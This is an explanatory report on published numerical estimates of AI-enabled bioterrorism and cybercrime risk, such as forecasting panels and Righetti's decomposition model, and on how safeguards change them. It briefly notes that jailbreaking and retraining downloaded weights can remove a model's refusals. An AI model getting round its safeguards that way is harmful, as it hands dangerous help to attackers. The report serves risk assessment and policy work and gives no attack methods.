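# Published numerical estimates of AI-enabled biological and cyber risk after mitigations

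## What an estimate of risk after mitigations measures

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods and write working computer code. A person who wants to start an epidemic or break into a company's network can use those abilities. A few research groups have tried to estimate the harm that could result, either as the chance of a disaster in a given year or as deaths or dollars lost per year.

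AI developers try to limit such misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, watching for suspicious customers and restricting who may use the most capable systems. These measures are called mitigations or safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains when stated mitigations are in place, so it has no definite meaning unless those mitigations are listed.

California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises the threshold in both laws as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that wants to show its model stays below that threshold needs to estimate how much harm the model makes possible and how much its safeguards reduce that harm.

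### What to ask of a number

Two estimates in the same unit can measure different events. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a panel's estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research institute GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates the chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, and counts only those started by a lone attacker or a group of up to five people. Because his threshold is ten times lower but his set of attackers is narrower, the two probabilities alone cannot show whether he or the panel considers the danger greater.

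Estimates also cover different periods. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack at 50% over five years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 13% a year, because an 87% chance of avoiding an attack each year gives about a 50% chance of avoiding one for five years.

It also matters whether the estimate covers one model, one company's products or every AI system in use, because an attacker whom one company turns away can try another. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind includes this caveat in its safety framework, and that OpenAI takes other developers' conduct into account under the name "marginal risk". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) instead uses that term for the risk that AI adds compared with a world without AI.

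Estimating how much risk AI adds requires a baseline, which is the risk either with no AI assistance or with the AI already in use when the estimate was made. A new model appears to add less risk when the baseline already includes more AI. Murray and colleagues use a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI. OpenAI's threshold for biological assistance compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, use "baseline" for a world in which AI does not improve any further, which includes whatever attackers had already gained from the models of 2025.

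The mitigations each estimate assumes also need checking. Righetti labels his parameters "pre-mitigation". Halstead and Righetti assume by default that the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it run) with no safeguards on the model's use. They then ask their respondents about two other policies, one that keeps the model behind a company's own safeguards and one that gives vetted defenders a four-month head start.

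Many of these figures are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds, such as a model having a capability that none yet has. An overall forecast must also account for how likely the condition is. Suppose an expert puts the yearly risk of some attack at 1% if models reach a certain skill level and 0.2% if they do not, and thinks there is a 20% chance that they will. Her overall forecast is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.2%, or 0.36%, so quoting her 1% as the overall risk would overstate it by a factor of almost three.

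### From attempts to expected harm

Nearly all the models share one piece of arithmetic:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Anterola and colleagues multiply probability by harm for each route an attacker might take, then add up the results. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker, because AI could both draw in new attackers and let each attacker work faster.

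The invented case below concerns one kind of online extortion in three states of the world.

| State | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| AI without safeguards | 1,500 | 4% | $500,000 | $30 million |
| AI with safeguards | 1,200 | 2% | $500,000 | $12 million |

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, reach or damage that comes from using AI. In this example, AI doubles the chance of success and raises the number of attempts by half, so expected harm triples from $10 million to $30 million a year. Safeguards cut the added harm by 90%, from $20 million to $2 million, but they cut total harm by only 60%, from $30 million to $12 million. The other $10 million is harm that existed before AI, and a chatbot's refusals don't reduce it because the criminals responsible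 don't ask the chatbot for help.

The gap between the two percentages depends on how large the baseline is relative to the risk AI adds. If AI had raised the total from $10 million to only $11 million, removing 90% of the addition would lower the total by about 8%. If AI had raised it to $100 million, the same safeguards would lower it by 81%. From the table, a company could truthfully report a residual risk of $12 million, an added risk of $2 million, a 90% reduction, or a level 20% above the world without AI. Mitigations outside the AI system, such as a software patch or a DNA supplier's check on suspicious orders, also stop attackers who use no AI, so they can push the total below the level without AI.

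The table does not account for defenders' use of AI. Anterola and colleagues also exclude it from their cyber model, setting the benefit to defenders at zero and describing the result as gross harm. A net figure would be lower, but nobody has measured the difference well.

Uplift on a task also differs from uplift in risk, because an attack usually takes several steps, all of which must succeed. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success, the attempt succeeds about 3% of the time, and an AI that makes one step certain raises that to about 6%. Forecasters seem to reason this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of a laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from language models.

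*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024), an early attempt to estimate biological risk, compares each scenario with a version in which the attacker has AI. Walsh took scores from an OpenAI experiment in which 50 people with a chatbot and the internet, and 50 with the internet alone, wrote answers to five planning tasks. He treated the scores as chances of success and multiplied them by a notional toll of 100,000 deaths, which gave 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. Walsh offers this as a demonstration of the method, and the result should not be used as a risk estimate, because the accuracy of a written plan is a poor measure of someone's ability to carry it out and OpenAI's researchers had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The calculation also leaves out how often anyone attempts an attack, so the 1,200 extra deaths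 are per attempt, not per year.

### Where the inputs come from

Cybercrime happens every day, so researchers can estimate the damage by asking victims what they lost. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, adds worldwide spending on defence, and estimates the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 27 earlier estimates it reviews range more widely, from tens of billions to tens of trillions. Most of the damage comes from many small events. The FBI's 2024 figures, which cover only losses reported to it, average roughly $19,000 per complaint.

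A baseline of this kind lets anyone convert a percentage increase into money. For example, a 2% rise in cybercrime would cost $10 billion a year. But even a 20% increase, or $100 billion, would be too small to detect within an interval $900 billion wide, and Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that increases due to AI cannot be observed directly in the data. Different factors can also produce the same total. The $10 million in the first row of the table could equally come from 10,000 attempts with a 0.2% chance of success. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the values for each type of attack so that the sum would match the $500 billion. Loss data therefore provide a starting level for cyber estimates, but the uplift still has to be estimated from tests of AI models and expert judgement.

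For the most extreme cyberattacks, there is no estimate of even the starting level of risk. In a study listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, Matthew van der Merwe considers an attack on the US power grid that would leave around 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far.

Anterola and colleagues observe that in biology nobody can measure any of the three terms of the product, and that no later data can correct a wrong guess about large attacks, which have never happened. Walsh lists three cases: the Rajneesh movement's contamination of salad bars with *Salmonella* in 1984, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to use anthrax in 1993, and the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States. None of them started an epidemic.

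Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. If the true chance of a deliberate epidemic were 1% a year, there would still be about a 60% chance of fifty years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 95%. It is therefore hard to distinguish between two estimates that differ by a factor of ten from the historical record alone, so Righetti and others turn to interviews, surveys of experts and comparisons with better-documented events such as bomb plots. Their estimates are useful, but they reflect informed opinion, not measured frequencies.

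### Median and mean

Expected harm is a mean, so a small probability of a huge loss can account for all of it even when the median is zero. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would kill a million people. The mean is 10,000 deaths a year, but the median is zero because there is a 99% chance that no attack happens.

The median and mean can also differ widely across experts. If five experts put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 10%, their median is 0.2% and their mean is about 2.3%, with nearly nine-tenths of the mean coming from one person. Surveys in this field tend to report medians, which limits the influence of a single extreme answer. The drawback is that the most worried expert may be right, and the median would stay at 0.2% whether she answered 2% or 50%.

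The median estimates of risk with and without safeguards may also come from different experts. The difference between the two published medians therefore may not match the reduction that any expert, or the typical expert, expected.

The uncertainty in these estimates is usually lopsided. In Righetti's results, the upper end of the 90% interval is many times further from the central figure than the lower end is. Multiplying typical values together, such as the typical harm of a successful attack, therefore gives too low an expected harm. Murray and colleagues warn that their own method probably underestimates total risk where very large losses are possible, because their experts give ranges for average values, which do not capture the full spread of outcomes. They recommend modelling those losses separately.

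### Who has published estimates

Most published figures are for AI without safeguards, because researchers mainly want to know whether a capability would be dangerous enough to call for safeguards at all. For a well-guarded model, such a figure overstates the risk from the scenario it covers. It can still understate the overall risk. Righetti, for example, suggests reading his result as a lower bound for biology because he covers only lone attackers and epidemics.

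Only a few sources estimate the risk that remains after mitigations. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with generalist forecasters, how particular mitigations would change the chance of an epidemic. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters about their two release policies in the case of worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. Anterola and colleagues scale AI's added cyber harm up or down depending on how a developer makes the model available, using multipliers they guessed themselves. The research organisation SaferAI has built models of cyberattacks, described by Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), that link a system's test scores to an attacker's prospects, but the results are mainly estimates of uplift. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish assessments of their own models.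 They know more about the safeguards than any outsider, but they have a commercial interest in the answer.

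## Eliciting conditional forecasts from an expert panel on epidemics

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance of a large human-caused epidemic. Each participant first forecast the risk for the world as they expected it to be. They then gave further forecasts assuming that AI had reached a stated ability, or that governments and AI companies had adopted stated safeguards. With safeguards in place, the median expert's forecast was 0.4% a year.

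### The 2022 tournament

The institute had already collected forecasts of biological risk in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median biorisk expert gave a 3% chance. The gap was proportionally far wider for human extinction from any pathogen, which the median superforecaster put at 0.012% and the median biorisk expert at about 1%.

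These answers are less well supported than one might expect from a tournament. Participants normally wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds, but the institute excluded the questions about catastrophe and extinction from that process because it feared that a written debate about the deadliest pathogens would produce dangerous information. Participants instead answered those questions alone, in surveys before and after the tournament. Only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the second survey, and eight of the original 14 were graduate students.

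The answers were also hard to reconcile. Biorisk experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for the overall danger from engineered pathogens, but the two groups largely agreed in their estimates for specific routes, such as a laboratory escape or an attack with a biological weapon. Williams suggests that some participants may not have connected their overall estimate with those for the separate routes. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of a route that no question covered, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself.

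One reader asked whether the institute had mostly reached experts who were already worried. The institute replied that it probably had, since it had advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum and approached organisations that work on existential risk. It expected its experts to be more concerned than, say, people at the Global Health Security Conference, and it edited its text to say that its sample was unlikely to represent the field. It also said it was unclear what population a representative sample of biorisk experts would come from.

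The tournament had a more basic limitation for studying safeguards, because participants forecast the world as they expected it to turn out and so had to guess which policies would be in force. Two people could give the same number even though one expected dangerous technology and strict rules and the other expected neither. Williams proposed that future surveys include questions about the risk under particular policies, and the 2025 survey did so.

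### The panel, the question and the medians

For the new survey, the institute approached faculty at highly ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. It invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect five to fifteen hours of work. Only 46 of them, about 3%, completed the survey, between December 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and eight in laboratory biology alone. Most held a doctorate.

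The central question concerned a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. In the institute's follow-up survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues define "human-caused" more broadly than terrorism, including accidents such as laboratory leaks. If the 2025 panel understood the phrase the same way, part of its estimate covers the risk of accidents, which a chatbot's refusals would do little to reduce.

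The median expert's answer, which the institute calls the baseline, was 0.3%. This is a forecast for 2028 with no conditions attached, so it reflects whatever AI progress and safeguards each expert expected by then, not a world without AI.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants next considered 13 abilities that AI might have. For each one, they forecast the risk for 2028 again, supposing that a test in the first quarter of 2026 had found the ability. In one scenario, an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, this test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists. The table shows the main results for the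 experts.

| What the expert assumes | Median risk in 2028 | Difference from baseline | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond their own expectations | 0.3% | none | 1 |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 0.95 points | 4.2 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and both packages of mitigations are in place | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 1.3 |

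The institute reports similar results for the superforecasters. Since an epidemic must kill more than 100,000 people to count, a risk of 0.3% a year means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and 1.25% means at least 1,250. The actual expected deaths would be higher, because an epidemic that counts could kill far more than 100,000 people.

The institute's chart of these forecasts has a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval shows how much the median might have differed if the institute had surveyed a different 46 experts of the same kind, not how much the experts disagreed. When the 46 answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the interval runs from roughly the 17th to the 30th, so the 16 most worried experts could all have answered 20% without changing it.

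Oddly, the median is higher for the virology test than for the influenza scenario. A good score on a written test is only indirect evidence that a model could help an amateur in the laboratory. The influenza scenario assumes that very large numbers of amateurs succeed, so one would expect it to cause more alarm. The difference of 0.25 points may just be noise in a small sample. But the institute found rises of similar size for some of the other abilities too, and many people may move to "about 1%" on hearing any worrying news about AI. If so, the panel's answers are better evidence that experts expect AI to raise the risk than of how much each ability would raise it.

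Righetti used a different method and estimated a proportionally similar rise, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year for attacks by individuals and very small groups. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he drew partly on data from a forecasting survey, and the institute helped him run one.

### How much the mitigations removed

To study mitigations, the institute asked participants to assume that AI had already enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts, depending on the version of the scenario, to make living influenza virus. Participants then said how their forecasts would change if two packages of measures were in force.

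Under one package, frontier models, the most capable AI models, would have to be proprietary, with their weights kept private, and would have safeguards against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving answers it was trained to refuse. Under the other, major economies would require makers of custom DNA and RNA to check their customers and screen orders for suspicious requests.

With both packages in place, the experts' median came back close to the baseline in both versions. In the 50% version it fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, and the share of the added risk that the packages removed is:

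risk added by AI = 1.25 − 0.3 = 0.95 points

risk removed by the packages = 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 points

share of the added risk removed = 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 89%

Total risk falls by less, about 68%, and ends a third higher than the baseline. The 89% figure also depends on the small gap between 0.3% and 0.4%, in a range where people tend to answer in round numbers. The share would have been 79% if the median with both packages had been 0.5%, and 100% if it had been 0.3%.

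A more serious problem is that the medians may come from different experts. The invented panel below has the same medians as the real one and shows how much this can distort the result.

| | Baseline | With the AI ability | With the AI ability and both packages | Share of added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.3% | 5% | 2% | 64% |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 74% |
| Expert C | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 50% |
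| Median of the column | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 64% |

Subtracting the medians again gives a reduction of 89%, but none of these experts thinks the packages would remove more than 74% of the added risk. It is safer to calculate each expert's reduction first and then take the median, which here is 64%. The panel's mean risk with both packages is 0.93%, more than twice the median, because Expert A still sees a 2% chance of disaster.

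The experts were also assuming both DNA screening and AI safeguards, so the fall can't be credited to AI safeguards alone. Together the two packages reduce the median from 1.25% to 0.4%, or 0.32 of its former level. If each package multiplies the risk by some fixed factor, the combined figure is equally consistent with very different effects from the AI package. If the two are equally effective, either one alone would leave a risk of about 0.71%. But if screening alone would cut the risk to 0.35 of its former level, the AI package alone would leave it at 1.14%, only slightly below 1.25%.

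The institute's fuller description of the AI package includes both closed weights and measures against jailbreaking, but its one-sentence summary of the finding mentions only the latter. Closed weights matter because people who can download a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, and no defence against jailbreaking will prevent that. A developer therefore cannot cite the 0.4% as the residual risk of its own chatbot. The figure is a forecast for a world in which every frontier model is closed and the major economies all enforce screening, which no company can bring about alone.

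The comparison with the baseline is also flawed, because compulsory screening works against people without AI too and might lower the baseline, say from 0.3% to 0.2%. AI would then still add 0.2 percentage points with both packages in place, twice the difference between the published medians. Measuring what AI adds after mitigations would require another forecast, of the risk with compulsory screening but without the new AI ability.

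### Conditions that bring other news with them

An overall forecast is a weighted average of conditional ones, so a person's answers can contradict one another. Someone who gives the two median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the best team on the virology test, cannot consistently think that result is more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. At exactly 20%, she would have to believe there was no risk without that result, even from a laboratory accident.

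The panel's medians pass this check because most experts expected the abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the question concerned a test in early 2026. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that existing models had already crossed the virology threshold by the time it published.

Taken literally, the conditional forecast then implies a 1.5% risk for 2028. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters about an almost identical event (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage), the median was again 0.3%. The two panels had different members, and some of the later group may not have known about the test result, so the difference doesn't mean that any forecaster was inconsistent. Still, the comparison suggests people react more strongly to a hypothetical result than to the same result once it has happened. The 1.5% is better evidence of how much weight experts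 gave the test in early 2025 than of the risk today.

A condition can also change a forecast for reasons unrelated to its effects. Suppose an expert has to assume that all major economies have made DNA screening compulsory by 2028. She may infer that governments have become serious about biosecurity and have taken other useful steps, which would lower her forecast. Or she may infer that a frightening incident forced them to act, which would raise it. Her answer then combines the effect of screening with what she infers about the world from the existence of a screening law. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking experts to hold everything else fixed, but it is hard to know whether the experts manage to.

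The influenza scenario has the same difficulty. An AI that can coach half of all non-experts through virus synthesis would probably be very capable in other ways, and might speed up vaccine development or help investigators find plotters. One expert may include those benefits in her forecast while another leaves them out, so their forecasts would rest on different assumptions.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026, with some questions about cybercrime. Americans and others had reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The experts forecast reported losses for later years under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

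| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

Progress between 2027 and 2030 cannot increase losses in 2026, and 2026 was almost half over when the experts answered. They seem to have treated rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already advancing quickly in 2026. That inference is reasonable, but it means the 52% for 2031 may partly reflect what they inferred about the present, so not all of it should be read as damage that slower progress would prevent.

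These cyber forecasts also differ from the epidemic survey in what they assume about defences. The two scenarios describe how capable AI becomes, and the forecasters had to guess how companies and governments would respond. Many of them expected deepfakes and personalised messages to increase fraud losses, and those who forecast the highest losses argued that AI favours attackers over defenders. The figures are therefore forecasts of total reported losses at two speeds of AI progress, and they cannot be used to estimate how much any particular safeguard would save.

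### Choosing whom to ask

The 46 experts in the 2025 survey may not be typical of their profession, because the response rate was about 3%. People who already worry about AI and bioweapons have more reason to spend ten hours on the subject than people who think the idea far-fetched, and attending a workshop on AI and biosecurity also suggests interest. The superforecasters gave similar answers, which is some reassurance, because the institute chose them for their results in geopolitical tournaments, regardless of their views on biology. But they too had agreed to take a long survey about bioweapons, so their answers do not rule out selection bias.

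A larger, more representative panel would not necessarily be more accurate. Righetti gives examples from related fields, nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents, where specialists reached vastly different conclusions even when using similar models.

The institute has some evidence on which kind of forecaster is more accurate. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models, a few of which had their biological safeguards removed. The table shows the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

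| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the sample was small, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Parry and colleagues say that one noisy result cannot establish that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall.

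Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Most of the 2025 panel expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the best virologists on a written test, but it did so much sooner. The later group expected language models to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, but the trial found no significant benefit. Correcting only for the first error would raise the panel's risk estimates, while correcting only for the second would lower them. The second error concerns something closer to an actual attack, since making a virus requires laboratory work, but an eight-week trial of mid-2025 models is limited evidence about the models of 2028.

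The trial result changed forecasts only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey about three months after the first, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial result most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents what they would forecast if a future trial found that half the participants succeeded at the core tasks. The median forecast was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the 2025 panel gave if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The two questions were similar, since most respondents thought success at the trial's tasks would correlate closely with the ability to make influenza. Because the panels differed in composition, their agreement makes it less likely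 that the 1.25% resulted from who happened to take part in the first survey. Both panels could still share a mistaken assumption about how often someone with the necessary skill would try to cause an epidemic.

### Pooling very small probabilities

The forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round of the follow-up survey, a quarter of them put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The second figure is 200 times the first.

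The written arguments from the 2022 tournament help explain why forecasts differed so much. Forecasters usually start with how often something has happened before, but Williams describes disagreements about what to count. Some wanted to include attempted or suspected uses of biological weapons, while most counted only events that would have met the terms of the question. For most questions about bioweapons, that gave a historical rate of zero, so forecasters had to rely on judgement. Some thought technology would put a dangerous pathogen within reach of many more people. Others doubted that anyone would choose a weapon that is so hard to aim when bullets and bombs are available.

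Few people have practice distinguishing a 1 in 20,000 chance from a 1 in 2,000 chance. Both feel like "almost certainly not", and a forecaster who works in whole percentages may write 1% for either. The institute lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its coming projects. Discussion can narrow the range, and forecasts in the second round of the follow-up were much closer together after people had seen the trial results and one another's answers. But people also move towards the middle of a group simply because others are there, so closer agreement does not show that the new median is more accurate.

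The method of combining the answers also matters, because the most worried experts affect a mean much more than they affect the medians that the institute reports. The quartiles of the follow-up survey imply a mean of at least about 0.33%, because the top quarter of forecasters contributes at least 0.25 percentage points and the quarter below it at least 0.075. The quartiles set no useful upper limit on the mean. If four of the 77 forecasters had answered 20%, they alone would add a full percentage point to it.

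Some researchers prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies the n answers together and takes the nth root, so that an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out. It gives 0.29% for the five invented experts in the previous section, compared with a median of 0.2% and an ordinary mean of about 2.3%. But if anyone answers zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other answers. It also gives great weight to the difference between 0.01% and 0.001%, which the forecasters may not have thought about carefully.

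Future events, like the historical record, will provide little evidence about which method or forecaster was right. If 2028 passes without a large human-caused epidemic, that will favour a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of only about 1.01. Ten such years in a row would favour it by about 1.13.

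## Building biological estimates from past cases, attacker numbers and scores

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance of an epidemic directly. Righetti broke the question into six smaller ones, estimated each separately and multiplied the answers together. This lets a reader who disagrees with one answer change it and see how the result moves. His formula is:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

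He applies it to three groups of people who could afford the equipment: those with a doctorate in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else.

His main AI scenario assumes the results of two future trials. In the first, science graduates try to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. The share who succeed is 10 percentage points higher among those using the latest AI models with their refusals removed than among those limited to the internet and AI systems about as good as those of 2023. In the second trial, AI helps science graduates write an attack plan that a panel of judges rates "satisfactory".

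Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group would then rise from 0.15% (90% interval: 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he values the harm from the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion.

### The six inputs

The table gives his central values. Where there are three figures, they refer to biology doctorates, science graduates and everyone else, in that order.

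| Input | Today | With AI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same | Official statistics |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Expert surveys |
| Share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory | 67%; 26%; 26% | Same | Past plots and comparable crimes |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Terrorism records and comparable violence |
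| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | Same | Expert interviews |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same | Past natural epidemics |

The third row of Righetti's summary tables gives the share who get through, although the tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped".

The number of people is the best supported input. About 435,000 Americans earn a science degree each year. Righetti counts 25 years' worth of them, because earlier classes were smaller and old skills fade. He assumes that 60% could afford the equipment, and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world:

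435,000 × 25 × 0.6 × 3.5 ≈ 23 million

He rounds this to 20 million. The same method gives roughly 100,000 people with relevant doctorates, a figure he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

Laboratory success is harder to estimate because experts disagree about how much hands-on skill the work requires. Some told Righetti that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could learn from online resources and courses. He found only one earlier numerical estimate, in which 12 experts gave novices a 0% to 5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance.

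His own figure for science graduates depends heavily on how long would-be attackers keep trying. He assumes that half of them drop out each time the effort doubles in length, based on records of bomb plots and other terrorist plans and on a forecasting survey. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. As a check, he compares this with how quickly people abandon diets, online courses and New Year's resolutions.

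The median answer in the survey was that a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining these with the dropout rates gives a chance for the group as a whole:

| How long they last | Share of attackers | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| Six to twelve months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
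| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| Total | | | about 1% |

More than half of the successes come from the 8% who last a year. An AI system that only made these people somewhat faster would therefore change little. To raise the overall rate to 11%, it would have to make success possible for people who now give up after a few months.

Righetti also compared laboratory work with other skilled tasks. If a procedure has 14 difficult steps and an expert has a 3% chance of failing at each, as in one study of surgical errors, the expert completes it about 65% of the time. For novices, such comparisons gave estimates from almost 0% to 85%, so they do little to narrow the range.

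### Obstacles and motives

A person who can make a virus in a well-equipped laboratory may still fail to get the materials, set up a place to work or avoid the police. Righetti calls managing all of these "operational success". In one database, 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon succeeded (21%). He takes a loose upper limit of 78% from a study of 23 elaborate heists, five of which failed. He bases the lower limit on 32 plots to assassinate American presidents since the Second World War, two of which injured the target.

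These comparisons suggest a rate of about 20% for novices in general. But a novice who has already made a virus is probably unusually capable and determined, so their rate should be higher. Righetti writes that he raised the figure to 50% for this reason, but he uses 26% in his detailed tables and 33% in his opening summary. The published results are closest to what 26% would give.

Intent is the least certain input. Righetti defines it as spending at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus in order to cause an epidemic. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree. Dividing the number with degrees by about 20 million science graduates and 30 years gives roughly 0.01 people per million graduates per year.

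His second comparison again uses plots against American presidents. In the main text he counts 32 plots per 400 million person-years (one person living for one year), which gives about 0.1 per million. His value of 0.03 for science graduates lies between the two comparisons. However, 32 plots over almost 80 years, in a country with an average of about 175 million adults, work out to one plot per 430 million person-years, or 0.002 per million. This is about 30 times lower than the main text's rate.

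In his appendix, Righetti uses the lower rate for presidential plots. He also multiplies the number of people with relevant extremist beliefs by the share who act violently on them. Averaging the methods, he concludes that a given person has a one in a billion chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, or 0.001 per million. The main model's figure for science graduates is 30 times higher.

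An estimate can reasonably exceed the number of recorded cases, since police may keep foiled plots secret and plotters who give up early may never be noticed. Public records imply about one ricin incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison. Still, a rate of 0.03 per million means that about 0.6 science graduates a year would start work on an epidemic weapon, whereas the database implies about 0.2 a year for biological agents of every kind.

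### From a release to deaths

Righetti estimates that an attacker who releases a virus has only a 20% chance of causing more than 10,000 deaths, because most viruses cannot start an epidemic. He multiplies a 40% chance that some known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, and rounds the result up from 16%.

This estimate rests mostly on private conversations, and he withholds some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. In the forecasting survey, answers about whether a suitable design exists fell into a low cluster and a high one, so a value near the middle represents few respondents.

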